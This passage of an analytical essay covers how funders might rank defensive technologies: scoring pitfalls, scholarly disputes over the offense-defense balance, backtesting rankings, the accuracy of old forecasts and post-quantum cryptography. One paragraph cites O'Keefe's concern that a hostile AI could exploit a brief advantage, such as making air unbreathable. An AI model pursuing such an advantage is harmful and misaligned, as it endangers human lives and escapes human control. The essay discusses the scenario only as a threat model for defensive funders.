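Double counting occurs when two criteria measure the same thing, and it can reverse a ranking. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, screening led vulnerability finding by 6.6 to 6.0. Suppose a committee adds "attacks prevented" as a fourth criterion, also with a weight of 0.4. This is nearly the same as defensive gain, so vulnerability finding is again rated 9 and screening 6. After dividing by the new total weight of 1.4, vulnerability finding leads by 6.9 to 6.4.

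Long scorecards make double counting more likely. *Application of multi-criteria decision analysis techniques and decision support framework*, a study of which animal pathogens the US should restrict, used 21 criteria in five groups. Mitchell and colleagues recommend five to seven independent factors each for opportunity and feasibility. But correlation alone is no reason to delete a criterion. Deaths and hospital costs usually rise together, and a funder may care about both. A better check is to imagine two projects that are equal on one criterion and ask whether a difference on the other would still matter.

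Deleting a criterion can also reverse the order, even if every project has the same rating on it. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) discusses this problem in scorecards that group criteria under headings. Suppose "benefit" has a weight of 0.7, split equally between defensive gain and legal feasibility, and resistance has the other 0.3. If vulnerability finding and screening both get 7 for legal feasibility, screening leads by about 7.0 to 6.5. If the evaluator then removes legal feasibility, the weight of defensive gain rises to the full 0.7, and vulnerability finding leads by 7.2 to 6.6. The evaluator can prevent this by keeping the ratio between the remaining weights the same.

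Complementary technologies are harder to score because the benefit of each depends on the other, so no individual score is right. Suppose a tool that finds software flaws would prevent 10 hospital shutdowns on its own, because hospitals are slow to install patches. An automatic patch installer would prevent 5 on its own, because it would have few patches to install. Together they would prevent 60. A backup project would prevent 30. A funder who can afford two projects and scores each one separately would choose the backup project and the flaw-finding tool, preventing about 40 shutdowns instead of the 60 that the tool and the installer would prevent together.

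Scoring combinations of proposals would fix this, but ten proposals can form 1,023 combinations. Evaluators can instead ask applicants and outside experts which projects depend on one another, and score only those together. They will miss some combinations, particularly when a project depends on something nobody has proposed.

### Fixed scales and weights that match them

An evaluator can prevent a weak new proposal from changing the order of the others by fixing the scale before seeing any proposals. A 9 for defensive gain would then mean the same thing whatever else was on the list. Mitchell and colleagues consider written descriptions of the scores essential, and want them concrete enough to check. "Prevents at least 50 hospital shutdowns a year" is better than "large benefit".

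Fixed scales make the order stable, but it still depends on the weights. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45 on the original ten-point ratings, screening leads by 6.9 to 6.3, with or without the third proposal. The same weights favored vulnerability finding when the scale ran from the worse to the better of the two projects. The weights had a different meaning on that scale because it covered only three points of defensive gain.

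The weights have to match the ranges they cover. Schoner uses a made-up game about houses to show that neither location nor size matters more in general. In one house, the location is worth 20 units and the size is worth 5, so location seems four times as important. In another, the location is worth 4 and the size 10, so size seems two and a half times as important.

The same is true of defensive gain and resistance to attackers. An evaluator should ask whether raising gain from 6 to 9 is worth more than raising resistance from 3 to 8, not which criterion is more important. If the answer justifies weights of 0.55 for gain and 0.45 for resistance, gain's weight should triple relative to resistance's when the third proposal triples the range for gain. The new weights are about 0.79 and 0.21, and vulnerability finding stays ahead by 0.79 to 0.74. This method works well if people can answer the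 question consistently, but it can't make them agree about how much help to attackers they would accept in return for better defense.

### Which comparisons hold for every weight?

When people disagree about weights, the evaluator can try all of them, which is a form of sensitivity analysis. For the original three criteria, vulnerability finding leads for about 48 percent of all combinations of weights, and screening for about 52 percent. If everyone agrees that defensive gain matters at least as much as resistance, and resistance at least as much as accessibility, vulnerability finding leads for about two-thirds of the remaining combinations. That share is not the probability that vulnerability finding is better, because some weights are much easier to defend than others.

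The evaluator should vary the ratings too. With the weights that put vulnerability finding ahead of screening by 6.6 to 6.4, lowering its rating for defensive gain by one point reduces its total to 6.1 and puts screening ahead. Mitchell and colleagues ask raters for a best and worst plausible score on each factor, and find that people often agree on a range more easily than on one number. If every rating could be a point too high or too low, the totals would run from 5.6 to 7.6 for vulnerability finding and 5.4 to 7.4 for screening, so the ratings would give almost no reason to prefer either.

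Some pairs of projects can be ranked without weights. One project dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Screening dominates the third proposal on gain and resistance, so it ranks higher in any weighted sum that gives both criteria some weight. If the ratings are uncertain, the evaluator can require one project's worst plausible rating to be at least as good as the other's best on every criterion.

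Dominance is reliable but often leaves projects unranked. If ratings were random and independent, with no ties, one of two projects would dominate the other a quarter of the time with three criteria, but only one time in 64 with seven. A long scorecard may therefore allow hardly any firm comparisons. A dominated project can still be worth funding if the budget covers both, or if it complements something else.

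The evaluator can report the results as a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others undecided. In the example with two criteria, screening ranks above the third proposal. Vulnerability finding also ranks above it if defensive gain gets more than about 18 percent of the weight, which most defensive funders would accept. The order of vulnerability finding and screening remains undecided. Aires and Ferreira describe a family of "outranking" methods, including ELECTRE and PROMETHEE, that can also leave pairs undecided, though researchers have found rank reversals in these methods too.

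A funder with money for only one project still has to choose. With the partial order, its board can see that it must decide whether three more points of defensive gain and one more point of accessibility are worth five fewer points of resistance to attackers. The board can then give reasons for its choice, which would be hard if the choice rested on a lead of 6.6 to 6.4.

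## Do scholars agree on which past eras favored defense?

A funder choosing between two scoring rules could test both on past technologies and keep the more accurate one. This requires knowing which of those technologies actually favored defense. Military history looks like the best source, because scholars have spent decades classifying whole periods as favoring offense or defense.

Most of them did so to test offense-defense theory, which the political scientist Robert Jervis set out in an influential 1978 article. The theory holds that war is more likely when attacking is easier than defending. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, credits George Quester's 1977 book with pioneering the subject but says it proposes hypotheses more than it tests them.

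### Three labels for each period

Cannons strengthened attackers in the fifteenth century by making castle walls vulnerable, and new kinds of fortress later strengthened defenders again. Scholars disagree about when this recovery happened. The historian Michael Howard thinks defense was dominant by 1525, while the political scientist Stephen Van Evera credits the fortification techniques of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Ted Hopf compared European wars of 1495–1521 with those of 1521–59 and judged that the balance between offense and defense had hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with a turning point in the 1520s.

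Later periods allow a closer comparison. In 1998 Van Evera published labels for whether offense or defense had the advantage in Europe, from the eve of the French Revolutionary Wars to the 1990s. He rated military factors, such as weapons, doctrine and where armies were stationed, separately from diplomatic ones, such as alliances and the willingness of neutral states to help the weaker side, and then combined the two ratings. Fearon judged periods by how their wars went, counting a period as favoring defense if its wars were long and indecisive and offense if they were short and turned on decisive battles. His labels are relative, so "offense" for the nineteenth century means more favorable to offense than the years 1648–1789.

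| Period | Van Evera, military factors | Van Evera, diplomacy included | Fearon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defense | In between | Defense (1648–1789) |
| 1792–1815 | Offense | Offense | Offense |
| 1816–56 | Defense | Defense | Offense |
| 1856–71 | In between | Offense | Offense |
| 1871–90 | Defense | Defense | Offense |
| 1890–1918 | Defense | Defense | Offense until 1913 |
| 1919–45 | Offense | Offense | No label |
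| Since 1945 | Defense | Defense | Defense |

Both scholars label seven of these periods. Their labels match in three of the seven, about as many as expected by chance, whether Van Evera counts only military factors or also includes diplomacy. The three matching periods are not the same in both cases.

But the count depends heavily on how the years are divided into periods. Fearon's single judgment about 1815–1913 fills four rows of the table. If those years were one period, he and Van Evera would agree about military factors in three periods out of four. They also agree that the First World War favored defense, but Van Evera groups the war with the two decades before it, while Fearon treats it as the shock that ended the previous era.

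### What belongs in the balance?

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Van Evera includes diplomacy because an invader has a harder time if neutral powers join the victim. Fearon objects that this brings the theory close to saying that states are less likely to go to war when they act to avoid war. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, reports the same complaint from several other critics, who also think Van Evera's definition has too many variables to measure. The military label is better for testing a ranking of technologies, because someone evaluating rifles could not be expected to foresee British foreign policy.

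Scholars also have to choose whether to code the actual balance or the one leaders believed in. Van Evera codes both, and for military factors the two differ in four of his eight periods. The best-known case is the years before 1914, when European leaders expected quick offensives that machine guns and railways would soon prevent. Leaders' beliefs may be the right thing to code for explaining why they went to war, but a funder needs the actual balance, because the funder wants to know what a technology did.

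The attacker's objective matters most in classifying the era after 1945. A country with secure nuclear weapons is almost impossible to conquer, so most scholars say that these weapons favor defense. But the weapons do nothing to stop incoming missiles, so offense is stronger than in any earlier era if the objective is to destroy a country rather than occupy it. Fearon also classifies nuclear weapons as favoring defense, but notes that they make defense in the classical sense impossible and work by deterrence.

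Whether a technology favors offense or defense can also depend on the scale of the fighting. A rifle that lets one soldier in a trench hold off several attackers favors defense in a battle. A railway that brings up an army before the enemy has mobilized may favor offense in the same campaign. Both were spreading in the later nineteenth century, and there is no agreed way to combine their effects. Fearon considers it virtually impossible to determine a period's overall balance from its weapons and doctrines alone. He notes that Jack Levy, who reviewed the earlier literature in 1984, came to the same conclusion.

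Scholars also differ on whether to assume that armies used their weapons well. Tanks helped Germany overrun France in 1940, and most scholars think they favored offense in the 1930s. Yet by the 1970s and 1980s, many analysts thought that defense had the advantage on the border between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, where both sides had thousands of tanks. Fearon suggests that if every army in the 1930s had used tanks as well as possible, defense might have been dominant then too. On that reading, Germany's early lead in tank doctrine shifted the balance of power in its favor without making attack easier than defense in general. Glaser and Kaufmann assume that both sides use their forces well, whereas Fearon would let the assumption depend on the question. Someone assessing the tank itself should assume good use, while someone assessing Germany in 1940 should look at the doctrines that armies actually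 had.

### Europe after Napoleon

Van Evera and Fearon disagree most sharply about the decades after 1815, although they start from much the same facts. Napoleon had shown what a huge, motivated army could do. After his defeat, Europe's governments went back to smaller forces. Britain stood ready to oppose any state that tried to dominate the continent, and no two great powers fought each other until 1853.

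Van Evera codes the period as favoring defense in every respect. Mass armies had been able to bypass border fortresses without leaving most of their men behind to besiege them. Such armies required popular government and tended to encourage it, so conservative rulers gave them up. In his view, this restored the defense's advantage, and British diplomacy reinforced it. On this coding, the long peace fits the theory.

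Fearon replies that the rulers had not forgotten how to raise a mass army. If everyone keeps a small army and knows how to build a large one, whoever builds one first has a very large offensive advantage. He also points out that no new weapon or form of organization gave the advantage back to defense after Napoleon. Rulers may have kept their armies small and cooperated against aggressors because they knew how dangerous offense had become. Van Evera accepts that strong offense can push peaceful states to cooperate more closely, but thinks its other effects outweigh this one.

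So Van Evera and Fearon disagree about whether to count the armies that existed or the armies that governments could have raised. Both answers have some merit, but both labels have weaknesses. Van Evera's could have become obsolete within a year or two if one government had started conscripting on Napoleon's scale. Fearon's is hard to support with his own method, because he judges periods by their wars, and all four great-power wars he counts in 1815–1913 began in 1853 or later. For the earlier years he has to rely on an argument about what rulers knew.

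### Judging by who won

A historian who concludes that a period favored offense because attackers won eight wars out of ten can't then use the offensive advantage to explain those victories, because they were the only evidence for it. Levy argued in 1984 that predicting aggressors' success from a measure based on outcomes is tautological, though he thought it legitimate to use such a measure to predict how often wars happen.

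Victories also reflect which side was stronger. If a successful attack takes three times the defender's forces and the attacker brings four times as many, the attacker will probably win even though conditions strongly favor defense. Fearon thinks people often confuse the balance of forces with the offense-defense balance, so he looks for decisive battles between roughly equal opponents.

How often attackers win doesn't by itself show whether an era favored defense, because attackers choose which wars to start. According to figures by Wang and Ray that Fearon cites, great powers that started wars won between 52 and 56 percent of them in each of the sixteenth, seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, 74 percent in the nineteenth and 67 percent in the twentieth. Attacking may have become easier, or rulers may have become more careful and attacked only when they expected to win, which is Fearon's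 explanation.

Judging eras by the length and decisiveness of their wars avoids some of these problems, but Fearon admits that the method has others. An innovation that made stalemate less likely for both sides would shorten wars without giving attackers a special advantage, yet he would count it as favoring offense. Wars are also so rare that the method needs periods of about fifty years.

### Can the record of wars settle it?

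If the theory is right, the correct labels should line up with the frequency of war, and scholars could use that to choose between rival codings. Fearon tried this comparison with Levy's data on great-power wars:

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power, per year | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Median length of these wars | 4 years | about 10 months |
| Average deaths in battle among great powers, per war | 152,000 | 38,600 |
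| Wars with great powers on both sides, per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |

By his measure, the earlier period favored defense, and military historians mostly agree. Yet great powers fought one another about three and a half times as often in that period as in the nineteenth century, which is the opposite of what the standard theory predicts.

Other evidence supports the theory. Great powers have not fought a major war since nuclear weapons appeared, though Fearon notes that great-power wars had been getting rarer since 1495. Of 67 wars between states since 1815, 59 involved neighbors or countries less than 150 miles apart by sea, as one would expect if distance protects defenders. But he adds that neighbors also have more to quarrel about.

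He explains the peaceful nineteenth century by arguing that a strong offense makes war more of a gamble. Suppose a ruler values controlling a share x of a region at √x, so that each added piece of territory is worth less than the one before. If war is equally likely to end in total victory or total defeat, its expected value to the ruler is 0.5, the same as holding 25 percent of the region in peace (√0.25 = 0.5). If war can also end in a stalemate that leaves the ruler with half the region, and all three outcomes are equally likely, the expected value rises to 0.57, the same as holding 32 percent in peace.

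With two such rulers, any peaceful split between 25–75 and 75–25 is better for both than a decisive war. If stalemate is possible, the acceptable splits run only from 32–68 to 68–32, which leaves less room for a deal and makes war more likely even though offense is weaker. The history fits reasonably well. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no monarch of a major power lost the throne because of a war, while from 1815 to 1975, states that started a war and lost it had their regimes violently replaced 44 percent of the time. But a stronger offense also rewards whoever strikes first, which makes war more likely, and Fearon doesn't claim to know which effect is larger in general.

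Peace and war are a poor check on the labels if easy conquest can either cause war or discourage it, because a peaceful period could then fit either an offense-dominant or a defense-dominant label.

In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber (2000) studied technologies rather than periods: railroads, the artillery and small arms revolution, tanks and nuclear weapons. He concluded that technology can occasionally favor offense or defense, but that leaders' perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. Van Evera, by contrast, had found that wars followed the perceived balance even more closely than the real one. Lieber's conclusion that technology favors one side only occasionally suggests that many important technologies have no clear label, which is a problem for anyone hoping to build an answer key.

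Even the number of wars a state fought depends on which wars a scholar counts. Van Evera describes Germany, with its exposed borders, as one of the states that fought and started the most wars. Fearon, using a standard data set, finds that Germany fought in fewer than half as many wars after 1815 as France, Britain or Russia. Those three fought constantly at the edges of their empires, so a scholar interested only in wars within Europe could rank the states very differently.

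The theory still has defenders. Lynn-Jones finds many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive, including the argument that nobody can classify weapons as offensive or defensive. But he thinks scholars should stop trying to define "the" offense-defense balance and instead study several balances, which may differ for the whole world, a region and a pair of states. At a 2000 Harvard conference that brought together supporters and critics, however, Dan Reiter argued that the lack of supporting evidence was reason enough to abandon the theory.

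### How much agreement would a test need?

Coders don't have to agree perfectly for their labels to be useful. Suppose each of two coders labels cases as "offense" or "defense", and each makes independent mistakes at the same rate. A ranking method that is right more often than a coin flip will then appear to have a smaller lead than it really has:

measured lead = true lead × √(2 × agreement − 1)

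Here "agreement" is the share of cases in which the coders give the same label. A method that is right 70 percent of the time has a true lead of 20 points over a coin flip. If the coders agree in 80 percent of cases, the measured lead is 20 × √0.6, or about 15 points. The smaller the lead, the more cases it takes to be confident that the method is better than guessing:

| Agreement between coders | Measured score of a perfect method | Measured score of a method that is right 70% of the time | Cases needed, roughly |
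|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 70% | 40 |
| 90% | 95% | 68% | 50 |
| 80% | 89% | 65% | 60 |
| 60% | 72% | 59% | 190 |

(The last column gives the number of cases at which the 70 percent method has a four-in-five chance of passing a standard one-sided test at the 5 percent level.)

Agreement of 80 percent therefore seems a sensible minimum. Below that, the number of cases needed soon exceeds the number history is likely to contain, and at 50 percent the labels contain no information. The real minimum is probably higher, because scholars who have read the same histories will share some mistakes and so agree more often than they are right. Van Evera and Fearon agree about periods less than half the time, and eight periods would be far too few even if everyone agreed about all of them.

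### Smaller questions

Comparing single technologies instead of whole eras would provide more cases, but scholars can still disagree about them. Van Evera counts railways as a defensive technology, because defenders could rush troops to a threatened point and tear up the track as they retreated. The historian Evan Luard says railways helped armies win overwhelming victories in a very short time. They also disagree about firepower, which Van Evera thinks helped defenders and Luard thinks helped make wars short and decisive. In the case of tanks, John Mearsheimer doubts the common assumption that greater mobility favors the attacker.

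Scholars who disagree about an era sometimes agree on a narrower question. Van Evera and Fearon disagree about whether the decades after 1815 favored offense or defense, but both say the mass army strengthened offense when France introduced it. Both would therefore say that an evaluator who predicted this in 1793 was right.

Scholars who agree that an era favored defense may still disagree about how much its technologies contributed. Almost all historians agree that defense was strong between 1648 and 1789, when war was often a series of sieges. Many attribute this partly to the long supply lines that large, unreliable armies needed. Martin van Creveld disagrees, arguing that armies could have marched quickly but had no reason to while there were fortresses to take. Researchers testing whether anyone could have foreseen the value of better fortresses have to decide how much of the defensive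 advantage came from the fortresses.

Glaser and Kaufmann propose measuring a ratio between two particular countries, which doesn't require classifying weapons. Military planners already estimate such ratios in a "net assessment". Fearon finds this approach persuasive for a pair of states, but notes that it doesn't provide a label for the whole international system.

For a historical test, the question would also need a version without the technology. Historians could be asked, for example, "In 1870, with the armies and doctrines they actually had, how much larger a force would Prussia have needed to reach Paris if neither side had railways?" A question this specific avoids most disputes about definitions. Historians would still have to imagine a war that never happened, and they might well disagree. But several could answer separately, and a funder could calculate how often they agreed before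 using their answers to grade a ranking method.

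## Would such rankings have been right about past technologies?

Nobody appears to have published a backtest of a ranking by defensive benefit. A backtest applies a ranking method to past technologies, using only what people knew then, and compares the result with what happened. Hanke and colleagues come closest, but so far they have only proposed simulated reviews of past biological AI models. The evidence is therefore indirect and consists mainly of studies that check old technology forecasts and a few cases in which somebody judged a technology before its effects became clear.

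Backtesting has worked in a related field. *Forecasting technological innovation* (2012) uses it to compare hypotheses about how technologies improve, and finds that forecasts based on production figures are better than forecasts based on time. Companies and governments record those production figures. Backtesting a defensive ranking would require records of how much harm each technology prevented, which nobody keeps.

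### Building a fair test

The evaluator first needs a list of technologies drawn up at the time, because a list compiled today would consist mostly of technologies that worked. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright reports in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) that more than half of them did not appear in time. A backtest limited to the innovations that did appear would leave out one of the hardest parts of the ranking, judging whether a proposed technology will work at all.

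The evaluator then chooses a cutoff date and gives the raters only material from before it. The material should cover what rival laboratories were building, since the baseline depends on it.

Ideally, the raters don't know how the technologies turned out. That rules out well-known technologies such as the machine gun, but an evaluator could use obscure ones, remove their names and exclude any rater who recognizes one. Current AI models would be poor raters because their training data covers the outcomes.

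Asking people to imagine what they would have predicted is a poor way to test a ranking method. AI Impacts' *Description vs simulated prediction* gives the example of guessing what someone would have forecast about weapons just before nuclear weapons were invented. The guess involves so much subjective judgment that others can hardly check it. AI Impacts prefers to start by describing what happened, which is a sensible first step but doesn't test the method.

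The evaluator also has to choose the outcome measure before seeing any results. Historians disagree about whole eras, so the measure should compare a narrow outcome with and without the technology, as in the question about Prussia and the railways.

### How many technologies would it take?

The evaluator now has two orders, one from the method and one from history, and can compare them with Kendall's tau:

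tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 on average if they are unrelated. Suppose a method ranks five technologies A, B, C, D, E, and history ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Of the ten pairs, only A–B and D–E are in opposite orders, so tau is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. A random order would score at least that high about 12 percent of the time.

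For n technologies with no ties, the standard deviation of tau by chance is

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

To rule out chance at the usual 5 percent level, tau has to be about 1.96 standard deviations from zero:

| Technologies | Standard deviation by chance | Tau needed | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 66% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 60% |
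| 100 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 57% |

With ten technologies, a method has to order about three-quarters of the pairs correctly to pass the test, which is hard when the technologies are still prototypes. Even a method that good would fail about half the time, because chance would put its measured tau below the threshold as often as above it. The test needs at least twenty technologies, and fifty would be much better.

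The formula also assumes that the technologies are unrelated. Radar, radar jamming and radar-absorbing surfaces all depend on the contest between detection and evasion, so a rater who misjudges that contest will probably get all three wrong. A list of twenty technologies may contain only about ten independent cases.

An evaluator who tries many scoring rules on the same list will eventually find one that fits. With twenty unrelated, worthless rules, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will beat the threshold by luck. Real scoring rules overlap, so the chance is lower, but the evaluator should still choose the rule and its weights before looking at the outcomes.

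Tau doesn't measure the size of a mistake. Swapping two technologies that saved 500 and 510 lives lowers it as much as swapping two that saved 5 and 5,000, so a funder would also want to know how many lives the method's top choices saved. If the method produces a partial order, the evaluator can count only the pairs it ranks, but should report how many there were, because a method could get a perfect score by ranking a single easy pair.

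### How often did old forecasts come true?

Several researchers have scored old forecasts of whether or when a technology would arrive. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful if its error was no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a 1990 forecast that a technology would arrive in 2000 would count as successful if it arrived between 1997 and 2003.

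In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more about population and the economy as well as technology. The foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned the study because it uses such forecasts to decide what to fund.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 predictions about the year 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged how far each had come true.

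| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, predicted in 1967 | A panel found the forecast good and timely | Less than 50% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | Event within the 30% window | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, on six subjects | Event within the 30% window | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
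| Kott and Perconti | 81, on military technology | A tested or available system existed, with partial credit | 76% |

The scoring probably explains much of the gap between 14 and 76 percent. Kott and Perconti didn't require a forecast to get the date right, and gave it full credit if any technologically developed country had a tested system, a product for sale or even an experimental version in use by 2020. They also dropped the forecasters' caveats. If any prediction that pointed to a promising line of research counts as a success, the rate rises to 89 percent.

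The 30 percent window is also generous because it grows with the length of the forecast. A forecast made 30 years ahead can be nine years early or late and still count as correct. This may partly explain why Mullins found almost no difference between forecasts of ten years and forecasts of more than twenty.

These figures cover only technologies that someone predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this a profound limitation, since failing to foresee an important weapon can be as harmful as expecting one that never arrives. A funder's ranking would likewise leave out defenses that nobody proposed.

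The studies agree more about which subjects are easy to forecast. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about sensing, communications and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. The 1967 forecasts about computers and communications were also far more accurate than the rest, at about 80 percent. Albright suggests that steady trends in cost and capability were already visible in 1967. These results are mildly encouraging for ranking software defenses, but less so for air filters and protective suits.

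The worst result for expert panels is Mullins's finding that forecasts based on expert judgment succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for those based on quantitative trends. But nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study, and some were hard to interpret. One predicted a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

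A funder needs to know both whether somebody else would build a technology and how much later. The grant for the sewage sensor saved 780 lives if another laboratory would have finished the sensor three years later, and 1,560 if it would have taken six. An expert panel could correctly predict that somebody else would build the sensor but still underestimate the grant's benefit by half, if it expected a delay of three years instead of six.

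Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* advises against drawing major conclusions from the Mullins study, which Open Philanthropy had funded. Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when an event would first happen, which led to some odd verdicts. Old forecasts also rarely state how confident the forecaster was. Getting half of them right is a fine result for a forecaster who was 50 percent sure of each, but a poor one for a forecaster who was 90 percent sure. There is also usually no simple baseline, such as extending a trend line, to show how hard the forecasts were.

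A more basic problem is that these studies measure whether a technology arrived, not which side it helped. Someone who predicted in the 1990s that swarms of armed drones would exist by 2020 could get full credit without knowing whether drones would favor attackers. The success rates are therefore some evidence about the accuracy of one input to a ranking, but almost none about the accuracy of the ranking itself.

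### Four judgments made in advance

A few people did judge in advance whether a technology would favor attack or defense. Hiram Maxim claimed that his machine gun would make war impossible, but he had a financial interest in selling it, and he was badly wrong. A rater with a narrower question, such as whether the gun would make it harder for infantry to cross open ground, could have answered correctly at the time. The rater would also have had to specify the opponents, because the gun could help a conquering army too. A British-led army used Maxim guns at Omdurman in 1898 in its conquest of Sudan.

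Soviet officials dismissed Pyotr Ufimtsev's radar work, which later contributed to the American stealth bomber. The forecast studies leave out this kind of error, where people overlook a technology altogether. A backtest that started with a list of promising military projects from the 1960s would also miss it, because Ufimtsev's work wouldn't have been on the list.

Missile defense is also difficult to score because the United States never built the full shield that Reagan proposed in 1983. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1972 to limit missile defense, partly because they feared that shields would encourage both sides to build more missiles. Reagan proposed his shield despite that agreement, and two years later his adviser Paul Nitze said that extra defenses had to cost less than the extra missiles needed to overcome them, a condition that resembles a cost ratio. Nobody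 can check whether the full shield would have met that condition or provoked the reaction that critics feared. The same problem arises whenever governments listen to a warning, because the evidence that would have tested it never appears.

The American controls on encryption in the 1990s, which the government justified by concerns about crime and national security, largely failed, so there is an outcome to examine, though people still disagree about it. Encryption protects payments and private messages from thieves, but it also hides criminals' messages from the police, and ransomware gangs use it to lock their victims' files. It probably ranks high as a defense if the measure is money stolen online, but it ranks much lower if the measure is the number of crimes the police can solve. Sandberg lists encryption among the technologies whose overall value remains unsettled or deeply contested.

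We can't estimate a success rate from these four cases. Sandberg chose Maxim and Ufimtsev as examples of failure, and people remember such stories because the mistakes were so large. They rarely tell stories about correct judgments, such as a censor rightly finding a physics book harmless. Open Philanthropy complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting also rely on selected examples, with optimists listing forecasts that came true and pessimists listing ones that didn't.

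### Post-quantum cryptography

Encryption that can withstand quantum computers is a better test, because people judged it in advance and the outcome is still open. Sandberg calls it a clear example of differential development. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all of the encryption in use when he wrote, and organizations including Google and the US National Security Agency were racing to prepare replacements before such a computer existed.

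On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published an attack, found by its unreleased Claude models, on part of the mathematics behind those replacements. The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on problems of this kind being hard. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes the effect on the two standards as slight.

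A panel of cryptographers explains the result in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Against the current standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few. But if engineers scaled up the standards in a certain way, the standards' security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

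Another known attack still takes less computation than the new one, so the standards are no easier to break for now. But CIRG expects somebody to improve the new attack soon and doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten the standards. Other results in the same release strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give attackers fewer openings. A funder who had ranked "post-quantum cryptography" as a single item could not record that one version now looks somewhat riskier and another somewhat safer.

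CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, combining schemes that depend on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a broken scheme quickly. Collingridge would have approved of these measures because they make a mistaken choice easier to correct.

Two days after Anthropic's release, the case for replacing older encryption grew stronger for a different reason. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that AI companies had told the US government about discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. Officials saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged those who run or supply the government's most sensitive networks to switch faster. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that a common type of encryption, 256-bit elliptic curves, is probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He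 thinks ML-KEM and ML-DSA are holding up well, and is somewhat reassured that AI companies have examined them and found only a theoretical attack.

If Valsorda is right, people who ranked post-quantum encryption highly years ago chose well, but partly by luck. They expected it to protect against quantum computers, and some of its benefit may come from replacing codes that AI has weakened. They would get full credit in a backtest that compared only the ranks. Checking their reasons as well would lower their score, but it would better show whether to trust their next ranking.

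### Does the balance ever move?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the offense-defense balance rarely changes, even during technological revolutions. He points out that the share of the world's population killed in war shows no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013. Computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, but neither hackers nor defenders have won. He tentatively suggests this is because attackers usually have to defend themselves too, so a technology that favors one activity doesn't favor one side for long. If he is right, most technologies differ little in their effect on the balance, and even a good ranking method would have a tau too small to detect.

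In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, O'Keefe (2024) replies that deaths in war don't measure the balance, because a strong defense can make wars longer and bloodier, as in the First World War. He suggests looking at territory instead, and notes that four countries now control about 30 percent of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago must have controlled far less than 1 percent. But that change also reflects population growth and better government, so territory is also an imperfect measure.

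O'Keefe's stronger argument is that a temporary advantage can do permanent damage. A people that an invader has wiped out gains nothing if the balance later returns to normal. O'Keefe is mainly concerned with a hostile AI, which might need only a brief advantage and might not be vulnerable to its own weapons. For example, it could make the air unbreathable without harming itself much. The same is partly true of a terrorist with a pathogen and no country to protect, so Tabarrok's explanation for the stability doesn't cover some of the threats that defensive funders care about most.

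O'Keefe also observes that the worst wars have become deadlier. Wars that killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world were unknown before 1600 but have happened several times a century since. One reader attributed this instead to wars now involving more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the country's population but barely affected the global death rate.

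Even if the overall balance has been stable, individual defenses may have made a large difference. Suppose that new weapons would add 400 deaths a year and new defenses prevent 400. Total deaths would stay the same, but without the defenses 400 more people would die every year. Computer viruses may have remained a manageable problem because people kept writing patches and antivirus software. Researchers can't tell from a long-run trend in deaths how much any one defense contributed. They have to estimate what would have happened without it.

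## How do funders choose defensive projects in practice?

Funders have to choose defensive projects before anyone has tested a method for ranking them. Most funders working on AI and biosecurity name a few priority areas, ask for a short proposal and let a small group decide. They publish rules describing what they look for but rarely explain why they turned a project down, so it is hard to tell how closely they follow those rules.

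### ARIA's portfolios

The most detailed rules come from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. On May 20, 2026, it offered £20 million for software backed by mathematical proofs of security that a computer can check. Under ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), three to six "blue teams" get about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build components such as a secure login server. One independent red team gets £2 million to £3 million to attack them.

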